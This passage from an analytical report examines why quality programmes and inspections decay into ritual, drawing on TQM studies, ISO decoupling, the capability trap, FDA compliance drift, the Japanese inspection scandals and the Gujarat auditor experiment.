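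Late adopters were not necessarily cynical. Kennedy and Fiss (2009), in *Institutionalization, Framing, and Diffusion*, returned to TQM in American hospitals and argued that economic and social motives interact in these decisions, and that how a hospital frames the choice matters for early and late adopters alike. A late adopter may sincerely want to improve care and also want to look respectable. Its programme can still end up existing in name only if looking respectable is easier and comes first.

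### How success stories replaced the statistics

*The rhetoric and reality of total quality management* (Zbaracki, 1998) used interviews, documents and observation to trace TQM inside five organisations. The organisations included government bodies and businesses, and had adopted TQM for different reasons. According to *Rhetoric vs. Reality*, a Talking About Organizations podcast page about the study, Zbaracki sought cases with little in common apart from TQM.

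Managers first heard about TQM through success stories from other organisations and built their own programmes on them. The statistical methods were much harder to pass on, and people found them intimidating, according to AcaWiki's summary of *The rhetoric and reality of Total Quality Management*. Managers then reported only what had gone well in their own programmes, and their accounts became the success stories that the next organisation heard. The gap between talk and practice widened until workers at some sites had little idea what TQM was.

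Selective reporting can make TQM look more successful than it is, even if every account is true. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 organisations try TQM, it works in 30 of them, and managers publicise 80% of the successes and 5% of the failures. The public then hears about 24 successes and three or four failures, and a manager who reads all these accounts will conclude that TQM works nearly nine times out of ten. This would help to explain why Polito's review of the writing on Deming's philosophy found mostly success stories.

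Losing the statistics did particular damage, because control charts were the part of the programme that could show a manager that things were not improving. An organisation without them still had the meetings, slogans and stories, but no figures that might show the slogans and stories were wrong.

Zbaracki studied only five organisations and chose them for variety, not as a representative sample, so the study cannot show how common this was. It is better evidence of how it happened. The same gap opened in very different organisations, which suggests that it did not depend on one bad manager or one unsuitable industry.

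### Certificates without the practice

Research on certified firms suggests that outside audits often fail to prevent adoption in name only, even though somebody other than the manager checks whether the programme exists.

Boiral (2007), in *Corporate greening through ISO 14001*, studied nine Canadian organisations certified to an environmental management standard that works much like ISO 9001. Adopting it tended to lead to ceremonial behaviour, intended to give a superficial appearance of compliance. Boiral's earlier *ISO 9000: Outside the Iron Cage*, on the family of quality standards that includes ISO 9001, notes that managers often have to adopt the system without really knowing what it requires or what it will mean for employees. Such managers have a deadline for certification but no particular problem for the system to solve.

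Not every certified firm behaves like this. *ISO 9000: integration rationales and organizational impacts* (2007) sorts adopters into four groups by their motives: quality enthusiasts, ISO integrators, ritual integrators and dissidents. An average can hide large differences between them. For example, if certification raised performance by six points on average, but a third of firms adopted it only as a ritual and gained nothing, the rest would have gained an average of nine points. Levine and Toffel's finding of good average results and Boiral's account of ceremonial adoption could therefore both be accurate.

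Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, describe how a firm that wants a certificate for legitimacy may not carry out the requirements well enough to get the results the standard was meant to produce. They call this "decoupling" and argue that it threatens the usefulness of such standards for governing companies. Customers and regulators who see only the certificate cannot tell which firms carry out the requirements well.

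The way audits work makes decoupling easy. The auditor normally comes on an agreed date, stays briefly and relies heavily on documents. A firm can update its records in the weeks before the visit, remind staff of the procedures, pass, and then go back to working as it did before. Even an honest, careful auditor can miss this, because the firm is following its procedures during the visit.

### Telling practice from ritual

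An outsider who suspects that a check has become a formality can start by asking when it last changed a decision. A working check should sometimes delay a product, send work back or alter a design. Suppose one product in ten has a serious fault and reviewers find 80% of these faults. They should then object to about 8% of products, and the chance that they would approve 50 in a row is only 1.5% (0.92⁵⁰). A review board that has done so has probably stopped looking for faults or stopped reporting them.

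The calculation depends on the fault rate, which is often unknown. Fifty approvals could also mean that the work is excellent, or that staff fix their mistakes beforehand because they expect a serious review. Earlier drafts and test results can help here, since they would show the corrections. A more direct test is to plant a few items with known faults and count how many the reviewers catch, which will be none if the review is only a ritual.

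Another sign that a quality program is real is that its records include bad results. Any real process has some bad weeks, so figures that never vary are suspicious. Deming gives the example of twenty workers with a 2% defect rate. If each made 1,000 items, chance alone would spread their defect counts widely around 20, and the probability that all twenty counts would fall between 16 and 24 is less than one in a thousand. Counts that close together would suggest that people were adjusting the numbers or recording only some of the defects, as Boeing's inspectors said managers had pressed them to do, or at worst reporting inspections that never took place.

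A firm that cares about results will usually have tried to find out whether its quality programme works. Singhal praised General Electric for drawing up a profit-and-loss statement for its quality improvements. Unlike a typical success story, such a statement can show a loss. Singhal said the numbers might be estimates, but producing them at least made the company look at what it had achieved.

The dates on a firm's records show whether anyone uses a method between audits. If a procedure calls for a weekly check but most of the year's entries date from the month before the auditor came, the firm was preparing for the audit. A firm that follows its procedures for only four weeks a year can pass every scheduled audit, but one unannounced visit on a random day would probably expose it, because the chance of the visit falling in those weeks is only about 8%.

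If the programme has changed anything, the people who do the work can also say what. A machine operator who uses a control chart knows what to do when a point falls outside the limits, and can probably remember the last time it happened. At some of the sites Zbaracki studied, workers could hardly have explained what TQM was, though their organisations were telling others about its success.

Changes to the standard version of TQM are a less reliable sign of real adoption than the hospital study might suggest. The early hospitals adapted TQM and gained from it, but Zbaracki's organisations also adapted it, in a sense, when stories replaced the statistics. It helps to ask what a firm left out and why. A small clinic may drop control charts because it treats too few patients for them to be useful, and count its mistakes another way. If it drops them because they were difficult or embarrassing,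 and puts nothing in their place, it has removed the part of TQM most likely to reveal problems.

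## Why quality programmes that worked later faded

Some quality programmes cut defects sharply and still faded, so symbolic adoption cannot explain every failure. TQM fell from the third most used management tool in 1993 to the 14th in 1999, according to Repenning and Sterman (2001) in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened*. They accepted the evidence that firms that took TQM seriously outperformed their competitors, and wanted to know why so few kept it up. The question is especially important for a firm that hands inspection to its workers, because its inspectors may have left long before the improvement fades.

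### Quality circles

Quality circles were problem-solving groups that spread to American companies from Japan. In a study published in 1988, the management researcher Ricky Griffin followed circle members for three years and compared them with a matched group of employees who were not in circles. Members' job satisfaction, commitment to the company and performance rose for about 18 months, then fell back to roughly where they had started. The comparison group makes it less likely that a company-wide change caused the rise and fall. But the study tracked employees rather than products, so it provides little evidence of whether defects came back.

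*Quality Circles After the Fad* (Lawler and Mohrman, 1985) described a life cycle that would produce such a curve. In 1982, 44% of American companies with more than 500 employees had circles, and nearly three quarters of those programmes had started after 1980. Programmes were easy to start because consultants sold ready-made training, most people liked being asked for their ideas, and the first circles could pick the simplest problems.

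Serious trouble usually began when a quality circle presented its solutions. The circle had no power to carry them out, so it depended on middle managers who were not members and sometimes felt they should have had the ideas themselves. Some managers rejected the suggestions or never replied. Others accepted them with great fanfare, occasionally on orders from above, and then did nothing.

Circles that got past this stage ran into difficulties caused by their success. They ran out of easy problems to solve. Members wanted a share of the savings, and colleagues outside the circles resented that members could meet during working hours. When executives checked the savings from the early ideas, they often found that they were smaller than the estimates they had relied on to expand the programme. Circles then met less often, and continued mainly because members enjoyed each other's company.

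Lawler and Mohrman drew this from studies of many organisations but did not count how many programmes reached each stage. *Quality Circles in the UK* gives a survival rate for 27 of the first British companies to try circles. Researchers contacted them in 1981 and again in spring 1985, when about 40% of the programmes were definitely still running. If programmes had ended at a steady rate, about a fifth of those remaining would have ended each year (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). The survivors tended to have committed senior managers and unions that were receptive or at least indifferent. Redundancies and loss of management support ended others.

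### Analog Devices

Analog Devices, an American maker of integrated circuits, began a TQM programme in 1987, and the programme's success helped to cause the company's redundancies. Sterman, Repenning and Kofman (1997), in *Unanticipated Side Effects of Successful Quality Programs*, built a detailed simulation of the firm to explain how its factories could improve so much while its finances got worse.

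| | 1987 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Defects per million chips shipped | 500 | 50 |
| Yield (share of chips made that worked) | 26% | 51% |
| Time to make a chip | 15 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Deliveries on time | 70% | 96% |
| Return on equity | 7% | −4% |
| Share price | $18.75 | $6.25 |

A tenfold fall in defects over three years means that Analog halved them about every 11 months. Nearly doubling the yield meant that the factory could make almost twice as many working chips from the same number of silicon wafers. To keep everyone busy, Analog would have had to sell almost twice as many chips. If its sales had grown by 20%, the factory would have needed only 1.2/1.96, or 61%, of the wafers it used before, and would have had work for about six in ten of the people who processed them.

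New products could have filled the spare capacity, but a firm can improve a factory much faster than it can improve product development. Repenning and Sterman put the delay at a few months for something simple, such as the yield of a machine, and at several years or more for product development. Falling prices made matters worse. In the simulation, Analog set prices partly by marking up the direct cost of making a chip, so prices fell when that cost fell, but the company still had to pay for the same research, sales staff and administration.

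In 1990 Analog made the first layoffs in its history. Employees could now see that if they found a better way to make chips, they or their coworkers might lose their jobs. According to Sterman and colleagues, this undermined employees' commitment to further improvement.

A simulation of one company can show that this explanation fits the figures, but others might too. Weak demand for chips, for example, would also have hurt profits and led to layoffs. Still, the defect figures rule out the simplest explanation, that the programme lost support because it did not work. They also help explain why MacDuffie and Krafcik thought lean car plants needed secure employment. A plant that improves faster than its sales grow will have more people than it needs, and what it does with them affects whether the remaining workers keep making improvements.

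### The capability trap

Firms can also lose their improvements without laying anyone off. Repenning and Sterman carried out more than a dozen case studies over about a decade, in industries from oil to telecommunications. In almost every organisation, they saw a pattern they call the capability trap. They use "capability" to mean how much usable output a process gives per hour of work. It grows when people spend time on maintenance, training and finding the causes of defects, and declines as machines wear, procedures go out of date and experienced people leave.

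The trap works as a loop:

1. Output falls short of the target, so managers press people to produce more.
2. People take fewer breaks and work longer. When they have no more time to give, they skip maintenance, training and improvement meetings.
3. Output rises at once, because those hours now go into production and capability has hardly changed.
4. Managers see the rise and conclude that pressure works.
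5. Over the following months capability erodes, output falls short again, and managers apply more pressure.

The same loop can help a firm that starts by investing in improvement. Once capability rises, people meet their targets with time to spare and can use that time to improve the process further. But output drops first, because the hours spent on improvement have to come from production.

An example with invented numbers shows how misleading the first few months can be. A team works 40 hours a week, 32 on production and 8 on improvement. Its capability is 10 good items per production hour, so it makes 320 items a week. Each month it loses 5% of its capability and gains a little for every weekly hour it spends on improvement:

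capability next month = 0.95 × capability this month + 0.0625 × improvement hours

With 8 hours of improvement, the team gains 0.5 and loses 0.5, so output stays at 320. The table shows weekly output if the manager changes the improvement hours but keeps the 40-hour working week.

| Improvement hours | At once | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
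| Kept at 8 | 320 | 320 | 320 | 320 | 320 |
| Cut to 4 | 360 | 334 | 312 | 277 | 233 |
| Raised to 12 | 280 | 300 | 317 | 344 | 379 |

A manager who cuts improvement time from eight hours to four gets 12.5% more output at once and stays ahead for almost five months. When output falls below 320, cutting the last four hours raises it to about 355. That gain disappears within about two months, and no improvement hours are left to cut. If the manager then restores all eight hours, output drops to 256 and takes nearly two years to get back to 300. A manager who judges each policy after three months will choose the wrong one.

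Managers are also likely to misread why output rose. Repenning and Sterman imagine a manager who needs six more hours of productive work a week from each person and thinks the staff are slacking. Under pressure, people find two hours by cutting breaks and web browsing, and four by skipping training and improvement work. The manager sees six hours of extra output and concludes that each person had been slacking for six hours a week, when the true figure was two.

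Staff often help keep the mistake going. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress review the "liars' club", because everyone overstated their progress and hoped somebody else's problem would come out first. Managers who discovered the shortcuts took them as proof that they could not trust their staff, and supervised them more closely. When one company's new product development process failed, managers blamed undisciplined engineers, who said they had never had time to take the courses.

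Workers who inspect their own work have to fit checking and production into the same week. Anyone behind schedule, including an AI developer close to a release date, can catch up a little by checking less, and may not see the consequences for months. Managers have a harder time turning a separate inspector's hours into output, although they can abolish the post.

Repenning and Sterman first developed their model from two improvement projects at a carmaker and chose cases they could study closely, so their work cannot show how often the trap is to blame. Some programmes presumably fail because they were badly designed, and some workers really are slacking. The model is most useful as a warning against treating a rise in output soon after a firm cuts its checks or maintenance as evidence that the cut was wise, since the firm should expect that rise either way.

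### Why prevention gets little credit

The title of Repenning and Sterman's paper, "Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened", comes from a remark by an engineer at a car company. Suppose better maintenance reduces a plant's breakdowns from ten a year to four. Nobody can point to the six prevented breakdowns the way the mechanics can point to the four they repaired. A manager who never saw the bad years may reasonably wonder why such a reliable plant spends so much on maintenance.

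Promotions make this worse. One project leader told Repenning and Sterman that the company rewarded heroes, and credited their own advancement to delivering projects in difficult conditions. People who rise this way tend to favour others who are good in a crisis, and someone whose projects never reach a crisis has less evidence of their ability.

Prevention is therefore easiest to cut just after it has succeeded. An inspection that has found nothing for years, such as Boeing's check of the bolts on its lifting fixture, is easy to cut for the same reason. A firm can partly protect itself by keeping figures from before the programme began, so that later managers can see, for example, that breakdowns fell from ten to four.

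### Compliance in drug plants

Drug manufacturers have unusually strong reasons to keep up their routines. The law requires them to follow documented procedures, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects them, and a bad batch can harm patients. But in *Decay, Shock, and Renewal*, Gopesh Anand, John Gray and Enno Siemsen used FDA inspection records and found that adherence to procedures slipped between visits at many plants.

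The longer a plant had gone without an inspection, the worse its compliance tended to be. The analysis used the logarithm of that time, according to Anand, Gray and Siemsen's *Erratum*, which corrected the sign of one figure. Going from one year to two therefore counts as much as going from two to four, so the analysis builds in the assumption that compliance slips fastest soon after an inspection.

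Inspections halted the decline, but mergers made it worse. In the University of Illinois' *Tendency of operational routines to falter is widespread but fixable*, Anand attributed the effect of mergers to power struggles and fear for jobs. Acquired plants tended to recover, perhaps because the buyer was usually healthier and had better quality systems. Companies with several plants declined less than those with only one, according to a commentary in the Medical Industry Leadership Institute's *Better, But for How Long?* (2014).

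The FDA does not choose which plants to inspect at random. If it returns sooner to plants it distrusts, the plants with the longest gaps between inspections will be the better ones, and the true drift will be faster than the records suggest. During the pandemic the agency paused its on-site inspections, so many plants went longer without one. *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says* (Eglovitch, 2023) describes an analysis by the economist Emily Cuddy and colleagues. In 2022 the FDA carried out 79% fewer foreign inspections and 35% fewer domestic ones than in 2019. In 2019, 14% of domestic inspections and 9% of foreign ones led to a demand for improvements, and both shares had doubled by 2021.

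That doubling does not prove that quality fell, because the plants the FDA inspected during the pandemic were nearly twice as likely to have a history of problems as those it did not inspect. The more useful finding is that compliance tended to be lower when more time had passed since the last inspection, as in the earlier study.

A study of drug shortages offers some evidence that plants make better drugs after inspections, rather than just tidying up for inspectors, because hospitals and pharmacies notice shortages for themselves. Gies Business' *Study* (2025) describes research that found that plants the FDA required to improve were 96.4% less likely to have a shortage in the following 12 months, and plants where it only suggested action were 77.2% less likely. GAO had reported in 2016 that unfavourable inspections went with more shortages, presumably because plants lost production while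 they fixed the problems.

Badly run plants tend to have both poor inspection results and shortages, so a simple comparison can make it look as if inspections cause shortages. The researchers tried to isolate the effect of inspections with instrumental variables, a method that relies on differences in inspection results unrelated to the plant's quality. Such differences are hard to find and the estimates are very large, so their direction is more credible than their size.

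Outside inspection can also lose value over time. In the medical device industry, *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* found that a plant's inspection results reliably predicted later recalls, but less reliably when the same investigator returned. The study covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls over seven years, according to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017). The researchers estimated that rotating investigators could prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%. Nobody had tested this by rotating some investigators and not others, so the benefit could be smaller.

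### Florida Power and Light

In 1977 Florida Power and Light (FPL), the state's largest electricity company, had its seventh major blackout in eight years, the worst record of any American utility. Partly for this reason, it adopted Japanese quality control methods in the early 1980s. By 1989 it had 1,900 teams, and most of its employees took part, according to *FPL Group, Inc*. The teams helped cut the time the average customer spent without power from 100 minutes a year to 43, less than half the national average of 90. Injuries and complaints also fell.

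On 18 October 1989 FPL became the first company outside Japan to win the Deming Prize (*Implementing a Successful Quality Improvement Programme in a Service Company*, 1990). By then James Broadhead, who became chairman of its parent company that year, had made clear that the company would change direction, and in 1990 he began to return decisions to local managers. Many employees had come to dislike the long hours and paperwork. *Case Study* (Wiesendanger, 1993) describes a team in Fort Myers that went through seven steps to move a water cooler. The company also produced documents to satisfy the prize committee, and nobody read them after the committee left.

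Meanwhile the nuclear plant at Turkey Point had run at only 49% of capacity since 1987, and poor maintenance and equipment failures had cost $700 million in repairs between 1983 and 1990. Broadhead thought that John Hudiburg, who had led the drive for the prize, had not dealt with these problems adequately.

FPL's programme was therefore effective in one part of the company and ineffective, or ceremonial, in others. It does not fit the capability trap very well, because employees complained of spending too much time on quality work. But time spent on quality work counts as improvement only if it makes the work better. For the 40-hour team, four extra hours of filling in forms would reduce output immediately and add nothing to capability.

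Kolesar cited FPL as an extreme case of a company terminating its quality programme, but that seems too strong. Delsanter (1991), in *Life after Deming*, reported that the company was still looking for ways to improve after its reorganisation. Alyea (2012), in a blog post titled *Total Quality Management*, says that Deming's methods were later used alongside other techniques and that employees no longer had to follow one particular procedure. Broadhead shrank the quality department but kept teams and the measures that people found useful. It is harder to judge whether customers lost anything, because *FPL Group, Inc* gives no outage figure for the years after the programme was cut back to compare with the 43 minutes.

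### Programmes that lasted

In 1991, the chemical company Du Pont found that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the best companies in its industry, yet its plants ran for 10–15% less of the time. Years of cost-cutting had left its mechanics so busy repairing breakdowns that they had little time to prevent them. A team under Winston Ledet built a simulation of the problem and turned it into a game. Players who cut planned maintenance saved money at first, but their plants then became less reliable. Increasing planned maintenance raised costs and lowered output for a while before things improved.

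By the end of 1992, about 1,200 employees had taken part. Maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, while they rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants. The time between pump failures grew by 12% with each doubling of operating experience, compared with 5% elsewhere. Over three doublings, those rates would compound to gains of 40% and 16%. If plants volunteered, the better-run ones may have joined first, but the comparison is still stronger than most case studies offer. Company-wide job cuts later stopped Du Pont from extending the programme as far as the team had hoped.

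Ledet took early retirement and brought the game to an oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, that BP was thinking of selling or closing. About 80% of its employees eventually took part. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but managers had seen this happen in the game, so they carried on. The average time between pump failures rose from 12 months to 58, and failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998.

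One team at Lima stopped the refinery from burning off surplus butane. The work took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year. Team members had known how to do it for eight years but had believed there was no time or money for such things.

BP was cutting jobs at Lima at the time, and in 1996 it announced that it would close the refinery. Some people left, but those who stayed kept improving it, and in 1998 another company bought it and kept it open. So job security isn't essential in every case. Improving the refinery was the best chance of saving jobs at Lima, whereas people at Analog had reason to think that improvement would lead to job losses.

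Programmes that lasted also reinvested some of their gains. In the successful cases that Repenning and Sterman studied, leaders often put the time and money that improvement had freed into further improvement. This is difficult because cutting the budget by the same amount would look like a success straight away.

Lawler and Mohrman found a few companies that had made quality circles last more than ten years by reviving them for each new product or technology and letting them lapse in between. They found only one plant that had tried to turn its circles into self-managing teams. It had put every work group in a circle, and it gave the teams regular figures on their own performance when they ran out of easy problems.

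According to Pharma Manufacturing, the drug plants with the best compliance records had senior managers who treated procedures as non-negotiable even under serious cost or delivery pressure. These plants also checked themselves between FDA visits. Siemsen recommends such checks even when everything looks fine, and the drug-plant study discusses mock inspections involving senior managers as one method. A mock inspection can remind people of the rules and expose lapses, but the company can still ignore the findings.

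## Separate inspectors who failed, and what kept checkers honest

A company can also ignore problems while keeping a full inspection department. Several large Japanese manufacturers had inspectors, auditors and quality managers, yet for years some of those people broke the inspection rules or altered the results. Most of them worked in a separate section from the production workers, but the managers responsible for output usually decided how many inspectors there were and how much time they had.

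### Borrowed stamps at Nissan and Subaru

Every new car sold in Japan needs a final inspection, which the transport ministry lets the manufacturer carry out on its behalf. Only inspectors the company has trained and certified may do it. In September 2017, ministry officials visited a Nissan plant and found that trainees were doing some of the inspections.

A law firm found that trainees at five plants marked inspection sheets with name stamps borrowed from certified inspectors, according to Nissan's *Report summary of final vehicle inspection issue at plants in Japan* (2017). Some plants kept a ledger of the loans, and some foremen bought spare stamps without telling the inspectors whose names were on them. The practice was normal at many of the plants by the 1990s and may have begun at one of them in 1979.

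Nissan had given each plant a target for cutting staff and applied it uniformly, without allowing for the months it takes to train an inspector. This left plants with too few inspectors, or with nobody to stand in for one who was absent. After the scandal, Nissan slowed its production lines while it trained more inspectors. Foremen and their immediate superiors knew about the trainees, but the law firm concluded that the managers in charge of quality at the plants did not.

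Auditors missed the practice because the plants knew when audits were coming. Before regular visits from the ministry, headquarters or ISO assessors, foremen moved the trainees to other jobs or gave them certified inspectors' badges. Employees knew about the company's whistleblowing system but told the law firm they did not expect a report to change anything. After Nissan ordered all its plants to stop, trainees and other uncertified staff kept inspecting cars at several plants. The company recalled 1.2 million cars, according to DW's *Nissan recalls all cars sold in Japan* (2017).

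The ministry then told Subaru to check its own inspections, and Subaru found that its uncertified workers were also using spare stamps. Its inspectors belonged to the Manufacturing Quality Control department. According to Subaru (2017), the only audits were the inspection sections' self-checks and the ministry's audits every two years. Subaru had no staffing plan specifically for inspectors, so a sudden change in production could leave it short of them. The Japan Times (2017) reported that the uncertified inspections may have begun in the 1980s and that Subaru recalled about 395,000 vehicles.

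It is unclear how much harm the trainees did. Subaru had only four uncertified inspectors on 1 October 2017, and a few days later it had 291 certified ones. Both companies let trainees inspect cars only after somebody had judged them competent, and neither published a comparison of the defects that trainees and certified inspectors missed. The two cases are strong evidence that a plant can hide rule-breaking for decades, but they provide little evidence that more defective cars reached buyers.

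Later discoveries were harder to excuse. Subaru reported that its staff had altered fuel economy and emissions data from sampled cars, and Nissan (2018) described improper sample tests of its own. Subaru (2018) acknowledged that its first two investigations had missed further problems. After another ministry visit that October, the company found that some of the misconduct was still going on, according to Subaru (2019).

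### Falsified data at Kobe Steel

Kobe Steel supplied metal to makers of cars, trains and aircraft. In 2017 it admitted that staff had changed test results to match customers' specifications, or invented results for tests that nobody had done. Kobe Steel (2018) counted 525 affected customers by October 2017 and another 163 afterwards, though some may appear in both figures.

Kobe Steel had a quality control section, which decided whether a product passed, and a quality assurance section, which was supposed to check that inspections were sound. At the affected plants, both sections sat in the same department. The company's *Report on investigation into the causes* (2017) adds that people moved between manufacturing and quality during their careers. Somebody who had falsified data could therefore be promoted to supervise the people meant to catch falsification. Head office judged the plants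 mainly on profit and did not audit their quality.

One plant set an internal standard stricter than its customers' specifications, hoping to notice problems early, and refused to ship anything that failed it. As customers raised their requirements, the internal standard became impossible for some products to meet, and employees began to falsify the data. The inspectors formally had the authority to stop shipments, but the plant could not have met its orders if they had used it every time a product failed the standard.

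The misconduct had continued for more than five years at most of Kobe Steel's aluminium and copper sites. An executive said some of it had gone on for ten, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Kobe Steel blames data scandal on focus on profit, lack of controls* (2017). It came to light because head office began auditing quality after a subsidiary broke the law on industrial standards in 2016. In 2017 head office asked every site to compare a year's test reports with the original test data, and the aluminium and copper business found the falsification within weeks. But people at one plant interfered with the check, and the company handed the investigation to a committee of outside lawyers. The committee found that two executives had known about the misconduct since working at the plants and had not reported it.

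Kobe Steel's divisions offer a rough comparison. All four of its own aluminium and copper plants had falsified data, often with several departments taking part. Only one of its own iron and steel plants had done so, and the company attributed that case to an individual. The iron and steel business had set up quality assurance under industry guidelines that require independence, while the aluminium and copper plants did not meet those guidelines. This fits the view that independence helps, but the steel business may have adopted the guidelines only after the 2016 scandal. The aluminium and copper plants had also struggled to make money for years, which gave their staff a stronger motive to cheat.

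### Crash tests at Daihatsu

At Daihatsu, Toyota's small-car subsidiary, the checkers worked even closer to the people they checked. Before selling a new model, a carmaker has to show the authorities that the car meets safety and environmental rules. Officials watch some of the tests and accept the company's data for others.

Until June 2023, the office that prepared these applications belonged to the vehicle development division. From 2013, a single department within that division developed crash safety, ran the crash tests and wrote most of the crash results sent to the authorities, according to the *調査報告書* ("Investigation Report", 2023) by Daihatsu's Independent Third-Party Committee. Nobody outside the department compared those results with its internal test reports.

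In spring 2023 Daihatsu admitted that staff had cut notches into the door trim of test cars to keep it from breaking into sharp edges. For another model, they had tested the left side twice and submitted one set of results as the right side's. The investigating committee then found 174 more irregularities, the oldest from 1989. In 143 of them, staff had put false information in the application. In most of the rest, they had tampered with the vehicle or the test equipment.

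Daihatsu prided itself on developing cars quickly, and its launch dates hardly moved. Certification came last in the schedule, so any delay in design left less time for the tests. The company also built few cars for crash testing, so staff felt they had to pass each test the first time. Between 2009 and 2015 it cut the certification office to 43% of its earlier size, although staffing was back to about 70% of that size by 2021. Irregularities rose after 2014, as development sped up. Some of that rise may not be real, because Daihatsu's own search covered only models still in production or development.

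Daihatsu's executives believed strongly in *jikotei kanketsu*, the principle that each department should complete its own part of the work perfectly. The committee thought this belief made them see audits by outsiders as inefficient. Toyota's factories follow a similar principle but kept their final inspectors and auditors, whereas Daihatsu had no equivalent for its crash test paperwork.

Daihatsu did have internal auditors. In 2018, prompted by scandals at other carmakers, they examined the certification process by interviewing staff and reading documents. They concluded that there were so many checks inside and outside the company that nobody could falsify data. Daihatsu's internal hotline received 1,982 reports between 2011 and July 2023, but the company often asked the department where a problem had occurred to investigate it. The person who exposed the crash tests in April 2023 went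 to an outside body rather than the hotline.

When inspectors from the transport ministry (MLIT) visited Daihatsu, they found 14 irregularities beyond the 142 the company had reported, according to the ministry's *ダイハツ工業の不正事案に関する国土交通省の対応について* (2024). The ministry then retested the cars and found that 42 of 45 models met the standards, according to MLIT's *ダイハツ工業の不正事案に係る基準適合性の確認結果について* (2024). The other three, versions of one small truck sold under different brands, failed a test for fuel leaks after a rear collision. The staff who thought their cars were safe were therefore usually right, but without honest tests they could not know that the truck was an exception.

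All these scandals became public because something went wrong for the people hiding them, so we can't use them to estimate how often separate inspectors fail. They also don't show which change would have prevented the misconduct, because the companies had too few inspectors, tight schedules and weak audits all at once. To find that out, we need a comparison in which somebody changed only the checkers' incentives.

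### Paying auditors differently in Gujarat

The best such comparison comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law requires certain industrial plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution every year. The auditor reports to the state regulator, which can fine or close a plant. But the plant chooses and pays the auditor, so it may not rehire one who reports high pollution.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the usual system. For the other half, the researchers and the regulator made several changes:

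1. They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not pick a lenient one.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, usually soon after the audit.
4. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Even if every violation they reported was real, they caught only about 12% of violations (7/59). Suspiciously many of their readings fell just below the legal limit. Careless measurement would have produced readings on both sides of it, so this pattern suggests that the auditors were choosing the numbers.

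Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report that a plant met a standard when it did not. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The plants also polluted less. In a survey after the experiment, their emissions were on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of plants under the usual system. If emissions followed a bell curve, a drop that size would move a plant from the 50th percentile of emissions to about the 42nd. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator was most likely to punish them.

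This is much better evidence than the Japanese scandals, because the plants were assigned at random and the researchers did not have to rely on the auditors' own figures to judge their work. But the changes were introduced together, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from assigning auditors at random, paying them centrally or repeating their measurements. Honest reports would also have achieved less if the regulator had been unable to act on them.

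Increasing inspections alone had less effect. In a related experiment in Gujarat, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four researchers and their colleagues doubled the rate at which government inspectors visited some plants, but compliance rose only slightly. Random assignment had been useful for choosing auditors, but the extra visits, also assigned at random, were less well aimed at extreme polluters than the regulator's usual visits.

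### Which supplier auditors report more violations

Many large brands have auditors check their suppliers' factories for dangerous or illegal working conditions. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016). Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, as the Gujarat experiment would lead us to expect. They also reported fewer when someone on the audit team had audited the factory before.

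Some differences in how many violations teams reported had nothing to do with money. Teams with more experience or training reported more, and all-male teams reported fewer than teams that included women. Paying auditors from a central pool would not make up for a lack of experience or training.

Nobody repeated these audits, so a team that reported more violations may have been more thorough or just more willing to record trivial ones. The factories were not assigned at random either. A brand may pay for the audit itself when it already suspects a supplier, and those factories would have more violations whoever paid. The study suggests, but does not prove, that the Gujarat result also applies outside pollution control.

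### The drug plant's quality unit

A company that checks its own products cannot easily have somebody else pay its inspectors, but the law can give those inspectors powers that managers cannot take away. FDA rules issued in 1978 require every American drug manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the "responsibility and authority to approve or reject" ingredients, packaging and finished drugs. The unit must also review each batch's production records before release. The company must investigate any unexplained discrepancy, even in a batch it has already shipped.

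The production manager therefore needs the quality unit's signature, whereas OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of their Safety Advisory Group. The unit also writes down its procedures, so an FDA inspector can later see who approved a doubtful batch and on what evidence. Under FDA guidance, the unit should be independent of production. But its head still works for the company, and the rules do not stop a chief executive from setting the head's pay or hiring a more accommodating successor.

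The Indian company Ranbaxy got around such a system. In 2013 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to selling adulterated drugs made at two Indian plants and to making false statements to the FDA, and Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million. The rules on quality units covered those plants because they made drugs for the American market. Stop authority inside the company had not ended the fraud, but Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy executive who had investigated the falsified data, exposed it by taking the evidence outside the company to the FDA. He later received more than $48 million under a law that rewards people who expose fraud against the government.

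It is hard to tell how well quality units work in general, because every plant must have one and there are no similar plants without one to compare. In the drug-plant studies, compliance slipped between FDA visits even though the plants had quality units throughout. A unit may well need regular outside inspection to keep using its powers.

### SUBSAFE

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, gives its checkers similar powers and has kept them for more than 60 years. On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep dive, killing all 129 people on board. The Navy thought the most likely cause was a failed pipe joint, whose leak shut down the reactor. The crew then could not blow enough water out of the ballast tanks to rise. The Navy set up SUBSAFE that December to deal with flooding and the inability to recover from it.

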